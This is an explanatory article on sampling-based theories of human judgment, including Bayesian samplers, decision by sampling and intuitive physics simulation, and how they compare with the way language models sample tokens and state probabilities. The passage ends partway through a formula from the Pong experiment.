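# Sampling-based models of human judgment and what they say about language models' probabilities

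## What does it mean to judge by sampling?

Sampling-based models of judgment are theories in cognitive science about how people arrive at probabilities, estimates and valuations. They propose that a person brings a few examples or imagined outcomes to mind and bases the answer on them, rather than recalling a stored number or calculating one by formula. Language models also produce their answers by random draws, and people now ask them for probabilities, which raises the question of how similar the two processes are.

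Suppose a friend asks Anna how likely it is to rain tomorrow. Anna thinks of five past days that looked like today, remembers that rain followed three of them, and says 60%. Each remembered day is a *mental sample*, a remembered instance or imagined outcome that a person brings to mind when judging. Her estimate is the fraction of these days that were followed by rain, 3/5.

Samples can come from imagination as well as memory. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, describe someone at a village fair who wonders whether a single throw will knock down a coconut. She can recall earlier throws, her own or other people's, or she can imagine the throw, perhaps several times, with the ball taking a slightly different path each time. Either way, she can count the hits and misses.

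### What a handful of samples does to an answer

Five samples allow only six answers: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Anna cannot arrive at 55% by counting, even if that is the true chance of rain. Her answer is also noisy. Suppose rain follows 60% of days like today, and such days come to her mind at random. She will recall exactly three wet days only about 35% of the time. About 32% of the time she will recall two or fewer, and put the chance of rain at 40% or lower. The typical size of the error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of samples. For Anna, this is 22 percentage points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many samples.

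Counting works less well for rare events. If something happens 5% of the time, five samples will contain no case of it 77% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. With one sample the estimate is always 0 or 100%, so a single remembered hit gives the coconut a probability of 100%. Zhu and colleagues point out that a lottery player who has only ever lost does not conclude that winning is impossible, so people must somehow make the raw count less extreme. Their own model, the Bayesian sampler, adds such a correction.

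Drawing more samples makes a judgment more accurate, but high accuracy can take thousands of them. Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, estimated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to have odds of 1,000 to 1 of coming within 0.02 of the true probability. His method was cautious, and a modern calculation for a 60% event gives about 6,500, which is still far more days than anyone recalls before answering a question about the weather. According to Griffiths, Tenenbaum and their co-authors, people often seem to decide from one or a few samples.

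Judging by sampling assumes that cases come to mind about as often as they occur, and frequently they don't. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people think a word is more likely to begin with *k* than to have *k* as its third letter. The opposite is true, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter. More samples would not help, because they would be recalled in the same biased way.

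### Good Bayesians who fail probability questions

Sampling theories are meant to resolve a puzzle about human reasoning. Explaining the puzzle requires Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior probability for each possible answer, multiplies it by how probable the evidence would be if that answer were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled values form the *posterior distribution*, the probabilities a reasoner should give to the possible answers after taking the evidence into account.

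The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with someone who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. The day may turn out sunny, it may rain, or there may be a forest fire nearby. With some invented numbers, the calculation runs like this:

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of grey clouds if true | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.23 |
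| Rain | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.224 | 0.72 |
| Forest fire | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

Models built on this rule describe much of human behaviour well, including perception, movement, language and category learning. Yet people do badly when asked about probabilities directly. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, recounted in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sirota, Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues (2015), in *On Bayesian problem-solving*, call this the "Bayesian paradox": people act in line with complicated Bayesian computations but fail word problems that need much simpler ones.

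One reply is that Bayesian models describe only the ideal solution to a problem. That is fair, but it leaves open how a mind gets near that solution. In 2016 the psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that the brain approximates Bayesian inference by drawing samples, without representing or calculating probabilities at all. On this view, rain comes to mind about 72% of the time when Anna sees grey clouds. The posterior distribution exists only as that tendency, and her brain does not represent the number 0.72.

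A brain would not need to know the probabilities before sampling from them. The part of Bayes' rule that takes the most computation is the rescaling, which requires a sum over every possible answer, and a sampler can skip it by comparing two possibilities at a time. Suppose Anna is imagining a sunny day and thinks of rain. Rain has the larger product in the table (0.224 against 0.070), so she switches to it. If she is imagining rain and thinks of sun, she switches with probability 0.070/0.224, or about 31%. If she keeps this up, and is always equally likely to think of either of the other possibilities next, the share of time she spends on each approaches its posterior probability. Statisticians use this method, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, when a distribution is too complicated to compute.

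Even the comparison doesn't require explicit numbers. In *The sampling brain*, Sanborn and Chater (2017) point to the Boltzmann machine, a neural network from 1985 whose simple units switch on and off at random, influenced by their neighbours. Fixing some units to match the evidence makes the others settle into sampling from the distribution conditional on that evidence, although no unit stores a probability. Sanborn and Chater admit that Boltzmann machines do not scale up well, so this is an argument that such a brain is possible, but it gives little evidence about whether people have one.

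The proposal would explain how people can act like decent Bayesians yet state doubtful probabilities. A few samples are often enough to choose a good action but rarely enough to estimate a probability accurately. Suppose rain comes to mind with probability 0.72, and Anna draws five samples and takes an umbrella whenever at least three include rain. She takes it 86% of the time, but on those occasions she states the probability of rain as 60, 80 or 100%.

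The way people's answers vary gives some direct support to the idea that they judge by sampling. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review experiments in which people judged the same probability repeatedly, including the chance of rain on a random day in England. The answers varied although the participants had learned nothing in between. Someone who looked up a stored number would be expected to repeat it. But variation alone doesn't establish sampling, since a person might also look up a fixed number and report it imprecisely.

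### Coherence, calibration and the Brier score

Probability judgments can be good in several ways, and being good in one way does not guarantee being good in another. *Coherence* means that a set of judgments follows the rules of probability, whether or not the judgments are accurate. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

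Ben and Carla each judge the probabilities of heads and tails for a fair coin. Ben says 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. His judgments are coherent because they add up to one, but they are badly wrong. Carla says 0.5 for heads and 0.6 for tails. Both her judgments are closer to the truth, but they add up to 1.1, and this incoherence can cost her money. If she pays 50 pence for a bet that returns £1 on heads and 60 pence for one that returns £1 on tails, she loses 10 pence however the coin lands.

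The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For yes-or-no events, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Ben scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when the coin lands heads and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it lands tails, so his average over many tosses is 0.41. If he had said 0.5 every time, he would have scored 0.25.

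The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster distinguishes days when rain is likely from days when it isn't, which calibration does not. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who says 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). Suppose a colleague says 70% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. He is equally well calibrated and scores 0.15.

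People who judge by counting samples give coherent answers if they use the same samples for every question. Anna's original five days give 60% for rain and 40% for no rain, but if she thinks of five new days for the second question, her two answers may well not add up to 100%. More samples should therefore make a person both more accurate and more coherent. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project tested this in 2022 by asking poker novices, occasional players and experts about probabilities in poker. Coherence and accuracy rose together, both between the groups and from person to person. Earlier studies had found no such link, but the project's sampling model can reproduce their results too, so the link alone supports the model only modestly.

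### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network then computes probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

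A setting called *temperature* controls how random each pick is. The network first computes a score u for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities are the ones above. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, works through other values: at 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four tokens are nearly level. As τ approaches zero the program always picks the top token, and the same prompt always yields the same text.

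Temperature makes it hard to infer a model's beliefs from how often it gives an answer. A model that answers "yes" 55% of the time at temperature 1 answers "yes" 88% of the time at 0.1, with no change in what it has learned. Outside researchers can't always adjust the setting, either. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. GPT-5.4 allows changes to temperature and access to token probabilities only when reasoning is switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*.

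A network that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. When researchers prompted an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a similar instruction about the theory of gravity. Developers fix this with *instruction tuning*, which trains the network further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*, which follows instructions and acts as an assistant. Today's assistants usually go through two more stages, which raise the probability of responses that raters prefer and of answers that a program can verify as correct. The training no longer aims only to match how often things occur in text, so there is no guarantee that the token probabilities still match those frequencies.

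### Four things called sampling

"Sampling" can refer to several different operations on a language model, which are easy to confuse. A model that gets Anna's question can serve as an example.

In the narrowest sense, a language model samples when it picks a token. Suppose a model is asked for the chance of rain and, at the point where its answer begins, it gives "60" a probability of 0.44. Then 0.44 is the probability that it writes "60", and the 60% is its estimate of the chance of rain. Nothing in picking the token corresponds to a person recalling a day.

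Researchers also sample by asking a model the same question many times. For example, they might ask "Will it rain tomorrow?" in 100 separate conversations and get 72 replies of "yes". The tally estimates the model's *answer distribution*, the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to that question. The 100 answers are independent because the model starts each conversation without access to its earlier replies, whereas repeated human judgments seldom are, because people remember what they said before.

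Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of reasoning, before they answer. A chain might describe a front arriving overnight, the wind turning and the rain starting by noon. This looks like one run of Anna's imagination. The model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so even a long chain can amount to a single imagined outcome.

Finally, a prompt can ask for several candidates in one reply, such as five past days that resembled today. Of the four approaches, this looks most like what Anna did. But the five days are not independent draws, because each depends on the days the model has already written. Three wet days in a row, for example, may make the model more likely to add a dry one for variety, or less likely.

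These operations need not agree. The same model could write "60%" in every conversation, answer "yes" 98 times out of 100, and list five wet days.

### Why similar answers are weak evidence

Research on human judgment shows that quite different processes can lead to the same errors, so if a language model's probabilities erred in the same way as people's, that alone would not show that both arise from sampling. In the "probability theory plus noise" model, a rival to the Bayesian sampler, random errors corrupt the counting of samples and there is no deliberate correction. Zhu and colleagues show that the two models make equivalent average predictions for simple events and for combinations with "and" and "or", so they had to use conditional probabilities and the spread of individual answers to tell the models apart. Sanborn and Chater likewise allow that a brain that summarised the posterior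 distribution with a single bell curve, without drawing samples, might commit the same fallacies that they attribute to sampling.

Language models learn from text that includes people's probability judgments, some of them mistaken. A model could therefore reproduce a human bias just by predicting what a person would write next, without doing anything like counting cases. Better evidence of sampling would come from intervening on the supposed process, for instance by changing the outcomes a model has listed and checking whether its stated probability changes accordingly.

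## Do people judge value by rank within a remembered sample?

Anna judged the chance of rain by recalling similar days. People may judge what money is worth to them in much the same way, by recalling other sums and seeing how the new one compares. Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, proposed that people have no inner scale that converts pounds into satisfaction. They only compare a sum with others that they remember or see around them, and notice whether it is larger or smaller. Its value to them is its *relative rank*, the share of a comparison sample that it equals or exceeds:

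s(x) = (number of sampled values that x equals or exceeds) / n,

where x is the sum and n is the number of values in the sample.

Suppose Anna wins £10 in a raffle, and sums of £2, £5, £8, £20 and £100 come to mind. Her £10 exceeds three of the five, so its value is 3/5. A prize of £50 would exceed four of them, so its value would be 4/5, only a third higher even though the prize is five times as large. If she had just been looking at bills of £20, £30, £40, £60 and £100, and those sums came to mind instead, the value of the £10 would be 0 and the value of the £50 would be 3/5.

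The theory treats probabilities, losses and delays in the same way, except that smaller losses and shorter delays are better. People compare the numbers on offer with the samples, whereas in some other sampling theories they imagine how a gamble turns out. Stewart (2009), in a review also called *Decision by sampling*, motivates the theory with perception research showing that people are good at telling which of two stimuli is larger but bad at estimating the size of either one.

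### From comparisons to choices

Most choices involve more than one number, such as a lottery's prize and its probability. In the version of the theory that Stewart describes, people keep a tally for each option rather than using the textbook method of multiplying the numbers. They repeatedly pick one number from one option at random, compare it with a sampled value of the same kind, and add a point to that option's tally if the number is better. They choose the first option whose tally leads by a set margin. For example, if 55% of the points go to lottery A and the margin is five, people choose A about 73% of the time.

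The model adds points for money to points for probability. With no parameters fitted to the data, this simple rule predicted the direction of the majority preference in all 16 choices that Stewart reports from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky.

Tallies of favourable comparisons can also explain why adding an option that hardly anyone wants may change a decision. Suppose people choose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 30% chance of $33. Adding a third lottery, a 78% chance of $10, makes the 83% lottery more popular. The 83% lottery gains two favourable comparisons because it beats the third lottery on both prize and probability, while the $33 lottery gains only one, on prize. If the third lottery is instead a 25% chance of $30, the $33 lottery gains two favourable comparisons and becomes the most popular. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, extended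 the theory to choices among three options. In their simulations, the effect is stronger when people make more comparisons and weaker when more of the sampled values come from long-term memory.

### Where the curves come from

Economists usually describe people's attitudes to money with a utility function, a curve that gives the subjective value of each sum. For gains the curve is normally concave, so each extra £100 adds less value than the one before. Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) adds a steeper curve for losses and another curve that distorts probabilities. These curves describe choices well, but Kahneman and Tversky drew them largely to fit those choices. Decision by sampling offers an explanation for their shapes.

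Stewart, Chater and Brown assumed that people's memories reflect the sums they meet in daily life, and approximated those sums with about 320,000 payments into current accounts at a British bank. Small payments were far more common than large ones. Raising a sum from £100 to £200 therefore moves it past many remembered payments, while raising it from £900 to £1,000 moves it past few, so the curve of relative rank against amount is concave. Stewart found that this curve roughly follows the amount raised to the power 0.47, which means that doubling a sum increases its value by about 39%. Earlier experiments had given powers of 0.43 to 0.54 by asking people, for example, how much money would make them twice as happy.

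However, the match depends on the range of sums. When Stewart included the largest payments, the power dropped to 0.11, and all sums above about £10,000 had nearly the same value. He suggests that someone thinking about a salary or a house recalls other large sums rather than the price of a coffee. That is plausible, but then the curve depends on what people recall for each question as well as on the bank data.

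Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, follows from the same accounts having more small payments out than in. Suppose a person recalls payments in of £10, £50, £200, £1,000 and £2,000, and payments out of £2, £5, £20, £60 and £800. A gain of £30 exceeds one of the five payments in, but a loss of £30 exceeds three of the five payments out, so a coin toss to win or lose £30 looks like a bad deal.

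For delays, the researchers counted how often different lengths of time appear in text on the internet. If short delays dominate the sample, going from one day to two moves a delay many more places in the ranking than going from ten days to eleven. This would explain why people may prefer £110 in 11 days to £100 in 10 days, yet prefer £100 tomorrow to £110 the day after. Economists call this common reversal hyperbolic discounting, because the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

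People seldom put numbers on probabilities in conversation, so Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, used a different source for them, a large collection of British texts. Of the 65 sentences they examined about the chance of some event, 60 used words and five used numbers. Extreme expressions such as "never" and "always" are much more frequent in the collection than middling ones such as "a fair chance". If people judge a probability by its rank among those they remember, they should overestimate small probabilities, which rank above every "never" and "impossible", and underestimate large ones, which rank below every "always".

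The same curve accounts for a well-known violation of standard economic theory. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80% of participants preferred a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. On the ranking account, many probability expressions lie between 80% and certainty but few lie between 20% and 25%, so people choose based on the larger prize in the second case.

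It is impressive that one rule produces four familiar curves, but psychologists already knew their shapes, and the researchers had some freedom in choosing which payments and texts represented a person's memory. A harder test is to change the sample and see whether people's valuations change with it.

### Ranking as an efficient code

Ranking loses information, since it does not record how much more £50 is than £20. Rahul Bhui and Samuel Gershman nevertheless argued in 2018 that it makes good use of the brain's limited capacity. They relied on the efficient coding hypothesis, which *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* summarises as the idea that neural systems exploit regularities in their input to carry as much information as possible.

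Suppose a brain can register only ten levels of value, and 90% of the payments it encounters are below £1,000. If the levels are evenly spaced from £0 to £10,000, 90% of payments fall on the lowest level, and two random payments look identical about 81% of the time. If the levels are assigned by rank, each one holds a tenth of the payments, and two random payments look identical only 10% of the time. Without noise, a code with a fixed number of levels carries the most information when it uses them all equally often. Coding each value by the share of all values at or below it achieves this, and a value's relative rank in a sample estimates that share.

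An estimate of rank from only a few samples is noisy. Bhui and Gershman showed that an efficient code should then smooth the comparisons, so that a value just below x counts for less than one far below it. The smoothed estimate depends on the distances between values as well as their rank.

Several experiments support the idea that people adapt to the numbers they see. Frydman and Jin (2022), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, found that people's risk taking was more sensitive to payoffs they had seen more often. People were also faster and more accurate at judging which of two numbers was larger when they had seen those numbers often. Similarly, Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, found that people's valuations of lotteries responded more to probabilities they expected to see often. Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020), in *Efficient sampling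 and noisy decisions*, modelled the brain's information as a finite number of discrete samples. In their experiment, people judging which of two groups had more items adapted to the range of quantities as one would expect if learning its details took resources.

A brain could become more sensitive to common payoffs by gradually retuning its neurons, without recalling any particular payoff. So efficient coding gives a reason why ranking would be useful, but evidence for efficient coding is not yet evidence that people compare a payoff with a few remembered ones.

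### Supermarket receipts, rain and birthdays

Ungemach, Stewart and Reimers (2011), in *How Incidental Values From the Environment Affect Decisions*, tested whether prices people had just seen would change how they valued a prize. They let 180 customers leaving a university supermarket exchange their till receipts for a choice between a 55% chance of 50 pence and a 15% chance of £1.50. If people judge value by rank, someone who has just bought several items priced between 50 pence and £1.50 should see the two prizes as further apart and find the £1.50 more tempting.

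The estimated chance that a customer would choose the £1.50 lottery was 43% when none of the prices on their receipt lay between the two prizes, and 73% when all of them did. Income, total spending, average price and five other variables did not significantly predict the choice, so it is unlikely that people simply gambled differently after spending more.

Because customers had chosen their own shopping, the researchers also ran an experiment. They randomly assigned 200 university staff to judge products priced either at £0.19 and £3.80 or at £0.74 and £1.07, then offered them the same two lotteries. The safe lottery was chosen by 70% of those who had seen the outlying prices and 53% of those who had seen the prices in between.

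Two more studies used probabilities and delays. People described in their own words how likely it was to rain the next day, then chose between "a good chance" of a £5 voucher and "a small chance" of a £50 one. The small chance was least popular among people whose rain forecast fell between the two phrases. This pattern was statistically clear for forecasts above 50%, but the slope below 50% was not significant on its own.

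In the study of delays, 75 people, nearly all of them university applicants, thought about their next birthday and then said how much money in three months would be as good as £100 in nine months. The average answer was £58 for those whose birthday fell between the two dates, £77 for those with an earlier birthday and £70 for those with a later one. William Matthews tried and failed to replicate the birthday result, although another team found that birthdays can serve as landmarks in time.

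### Rank or range?

In the experiment with 200 staff, as in much of this research, the two sets of prices changed the range as well as the ranks of the prizes. The £1 difference between the prizes was only 28% of the range in the set that ran from £0.19 to £3.80, whereas the set that ran from £0.74 to £1.07 fell well within the gap between the prizes. People who judged a sum by its distance from the lowest and highest prices would therefore have behaved the same way as people who judged it by rank. The supermarket study only partly avoids this problem, because its analysis accounted for the highest price on the receipt but not the lowest.

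Range had a place in theories of judgment long before decision by sampling. In range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci published in 1965, a judgment is a weighted average:

judgment = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank,

where the range position is how far a value lies along the line from the smallest to the largest. When Brown and Matthews (2011), in *Decision by sampling and memory distinctiveness*, applied the formula to people's satisfaction with hypothetical wages, the best values of w were 0.32 and 0.43. If only rank mattered, w would be zero.

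Brown and Matthews argue that memory can make judgments based only on rank look like a mixture of rank and range. For example, in a set of wages of 5, 10, 15, 20, 23, 24 and 25, three of the other six wages are lower than 20, so its rank is 3/6, or 0.5. But 23, 24 and 25 are close together and easy to confuse, so each may be harder to recall. If each is recalled only half the time, the rank of 20 becomes 3/4.5, or about 0.67. This is closer to 0.75, its position in the range from 5 to 25, even though nobody has calculated a range.

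A full version of this model fitted the wage data about as well as range-frequency theory, but it needed more parameters. Brown and Matthews also simulated people who judged wages only by rank but had trouble telling similar wages apart in memory. Parducci's formula, fitted to these simulated judgments, gave w = 0.95, which would normally be taken as strong evidence that people use the range. A high w therefore doesn't refute decision by sampling, but this also makes the theory harder to test. An experiment that separates the two accounts has to change the ranks while keeping the range fixed.

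Stewart, Reimers and Harris had seemed to provide such evidence. Some of their participants chose between lotteries with prizes of £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500. Others saw the mirror image, with prizes of £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. The utility curve that best fitted each group's choices was concave for the first group and convex for the second, as expected if people judge value by rank, and £200 was worth more to the first group than £310 was to the second.

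The same researchers later withdrew this conclusion after finding that the fitting procedure cannot reliably recover the parameters of such models. The difference between the curves may therefore not have been real. The two groups of participants had also answered different questions, and people with identical preferences might seem to differ if one group faces mostly small prizes and the other mostly large ones.

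### A test that kept the range almost fixed

Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin designed an experiment to avoid these problems and published their predictions and analysis plan in advance (*A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, 2025). They recruited about 1,000 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 728. Each person first made 60 choices between options such as a 60% chance of $4.00 and a 77% chance of $3.20. One group saw mostly low sums and the other mostly high sums, but the ranges were nearly the same ($1.10 to $5.00 and $1.40 to $5.30). Everyone then made the same six test choices.

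If people judge value by rank, the group trained on low sums should have chosen the riskier option more often. They chose it 45.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the other group. The Bayes factor was 0.082, meaning the data were about 12 times as probable if the training had no effect as if it had one. Participants' ratings of how strongly they preferred their chosen option did not support ranking either.

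The wording of the options did affect people's choices. Half the participants saw the options as lotteries, and half saw them as jobs on the website with some chance that the client would refuse to pay. Among people who had done few such jobs, about 60% of choices were risky in the job version and under 30% in the lottery version. These people may have believed they could improve their chance of being paid by working carefully, although the instructions ruled this out.

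Forsgren and colleagues conclude that decision by sampling is false for this kind of choice, if independent laboratories can replicate their result. Their experiment deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it had more participants, compared answers to identical questions and did not rely on fitted curves.

Part of the theory could still be right. People may compare sums only with values from long-term memory, which an hour in a laboratory would hardly change. The derivations from bank payments would then still hold, but the claim that recent prices shift people's preferences would not. Alternatively, the training may have affected only the first test choice, before the test sums filled the sample. The researchers could not check this because they had not recorded the order of the test choices. They point out that such a brief effect would seldom matter in everyday life.

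Some evidence from other tasks also favours the rank account. One of Frydman and Jin's experiments did not have the range problem, and its results agreed with decision by sampling. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* reports experiments in which people learned the values of several options. The better a third, inferior option was, the lower people's estimates for the two good ones. A better third option also made some people choose more sharply between the good ones, and others less sharply. A model based on noisy ranking could reproduce all of these results, while two rival models, one that rescales values by their total and one by their range, each failed to reproduce some of them.

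### Relative value in language models

With a language model, an experimenter can put the whole comparison sample in the prompt. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) did this in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* with four models that are now old, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B. The models played eight imaginary slot machines with average payouts from $15 to $36, in steps of $3. For the first 20 rounds, the machines always appeared in the same four pairs ($15 with $18, $21 with $24, and so on). The models then chose between all possible pairs, with the full record of payouts still in the prompt.

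A model that used the amounts would choose the $21 machine over the $18 one. But the $18 machine had been the better of its pair and the $21 machine the worse of its own. GPT-4 Turbo usually preferred the $18 machine, and its choices changed a great deal with the prompt:

| Prompt | Chose $21 over $18 | Chose $27 over $24 | Chose $33 over $30 | Chose $33 over $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of payouts only | 17% | 13% | 13% | 90% |
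| Rate feelings about both machines first | 30% | 20% | 27% | 100% |
| Estimate expected winnings first | 97% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Record spells out the difference within each pair | 3% | 3% | 3% | 63% |
| Record lists each payout separately | 87% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Llama-2-70B chose almost at random in the difficult cases, but it too became accurate after estimating the winnings, and it became strongly biased when the record explicitly stated the differences. The two smaller models learned the task too poorly to be worth testing further. People show a similar bias, and asking them to think about expected winnings reduces but doesn't eliminate it.

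These results show that the models judged machines relative to their partners, but not that they ranked them within a sample. In a pair, the better machine has both the higher rank and the higher position in the range. A model that ranked each payout against the whole record would have got the answers right, since $21 outranks $18 in that record. The models may have associated some machines with winning and others with losing. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which could have much the same effect as estimating the winnings, so the bias may be weaker in them.

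In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. When each question came in a separate prompt, even small sums got strong ratings, and larger sums got only slightly stronger ones. The nine instruction-tuned models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, so their curves were much more bent than the usual human curve, whose exponent of 0.88 is estimated from choices rather than ratings. Eight of the nine also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate them about equally.

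Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums together in one prompt. Their curves became almost straight, with powers of 0.87 to 0.98. When they rated one sum at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the results fell in between. Being able to compare sums clearly affected the ratings, but Marks and Vollberg did not test whether it mattered which sums the models compared. Rating by rank would give a straight line if the sums were evenly spaced, but rating in proportion to the money would also give one. The ratings were also a poor guide to the models' choices, since most of the models chose between gambles largely by expected value and showed little loss aversion.

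Context can also change which product a model chooses. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat than when it presented it as a practical necessity, as we would expect of people.

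Sun and colleagues tested the explanation that people recall similar purchases, decide what kind of purchase they are making, and then pay more attention to quality or to price. The models' choices depended on earlier purchases in the prompt, but treating the purchase as a luxury made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. The models shifted their choices as people do, but apparently for different reasons. The experiment does not test ranking, because the cues described the situation rather than listing other prices.

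None of the three studies isolates the effect of rank within a sample. An experiment modelled on the one by Forsgren and colleagues could do so. Researchers could give a model two separate prompts, one listing prices of £1, £5, £8, £12, £15 and £100 and the other £1, £60, £70, £80, £90 and £100, and have it value the same £50 prize after each list. The prize's range position is 0.49 in both lists, but its relative rank is 5/6 in the first and 1/6 in the second. If the model valued the prize equally after either list, ranking within the listed prices could not explain its judgment.

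## Do people predict by simulating a few trajectories?

Recalling past cases helps less when none of them fits closely. Someone who sees a precarious stack of dishes has probably never seen that exact stack, yet can tell at a glance that it may topple. One explanation is that people imagine what will happen next. Each simulated run of how the situation unfolds, step by step, is a *trajectory*.

Suppose Anna wonders whether a tower of ten wooden blocks will fall. If she judges by simulation, she does something like this, though not necessarily consciously:

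1. She looks at the tower and gets a rough idea of where each block is.
2. She imagines one exact arrangement that fits what she saw, with each block shifted a little. She may add a small push, such as a draught or a knock on the table.
3. She runs the scene forward in short steps. At each step, approximate rules for gravity, friction and collisions turn the current positions and speeds into the next ones.
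4. She notes whether the tower fell.
5. She repeats this a few times, starting from a slightly different arrangement each time, and answers with the share of runs in which the tower fell.

The runs differ because Anna is unsure exactly where the blocks are and what might disturb them.

### The intuitive physics engine

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games. They built a model from such software and compared its answers with people's. In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 towers was to fall, judging every tower six times. The model's answer was the average share of blocks that fell, rather than the share of runs in which the tower fell. For example, if five runs bring down 10, 8, 6, 10 and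 0 of a tower's ten blocks, the model's answer is 68%.

The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings when it included uncertainty about each block's position, of about 20% of the block's shorter side, and a push about as strong as a light tap. When the researchers gave the model the exact positions and removed the push, the correlation fell to 0.64. One delicately balanced tower shows why. It would have stood, but most similar arrangements would have fallen, and people rated it among the least stable.

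In later experiments, people judged which way a tower would fall, or saw towers in which some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. They also imagined a bump to a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The fit got worse whenever the researchers made the model ignore something relevant:

| What people judged | Correlation, full model | Correlation, reduced model | What the reduced model ignored |
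|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tower would fall | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| Which way it would fall | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Whether a tower of heavy and light blocks would fall | 0.80 | 0.63 | Differences in weight |
| Which way that tower would fall | 0.78 | 0.41 | Differences in weight |
| Which colour would fall off a table bumped from any side | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |
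| Which colour would fall off a table bumped from a known side | 0.86 | 0.64 | Obstacles on the table |

In all of these experiments, the simulation predicted people's judgments better than combinations of features like height did. This counts against the alternative explanation that people had learned simple rules, such as that tall towers fall.

Battaglia and colleagues also estimated how many runs people use from how much their answers varied. Averaging four independent runs halves the scatter, so if single runs had a standard deviation of 0.4 and Anna's repeated answers had one of 0.2, she would be averaging four runs. People's answers were consistent with roughly three to seven runs, which was enough to approximate the model's predictions well in these tasks. The estimate assumes that all the variation comes from simulation. If people also use the rating scale inconsistently, the true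 number of runs is higher.

### Noise at the start and along the way

A prediction can go wrong because a person misjudges the starting position or because the imagined motion drifts off course. In *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, Smith and Vul (2013) separated these two errors with a computer game like Pong. A ball crossed the screen and disappeared behind a grey rectangle, and 52 students moved a paddle to where they thought it would come out. They caught it 69% of the time when the hidden path was short and had no bounces, but only 32% when it was long and had two.

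The researchers' model could add noise to the ball's starting position and direction to represent errors of perception. It could also add noise to the dynamics by changing the ball's direction slightly as it moved and whenever it bounced. The model predicted new answers almost as well with noise in the dynamics alone as with both kinds. It did much worse with perceptual noise alone, because people's performance changed with each additional bounce. Perception may matter more when objects are harder to see than the ball was.

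Players also placed the paddle too close to the middle of the screen. The average error was 24% of the distance to the middle in the easiest condition and 84% in the hardest. Simulation alone did not produce this bias, so Smith and Vul assumed that people expect balls to end up near the middle and combine this expectation with their simulations:

estimate = (m/a² + x/b²) / (1/a² + 1/b²),

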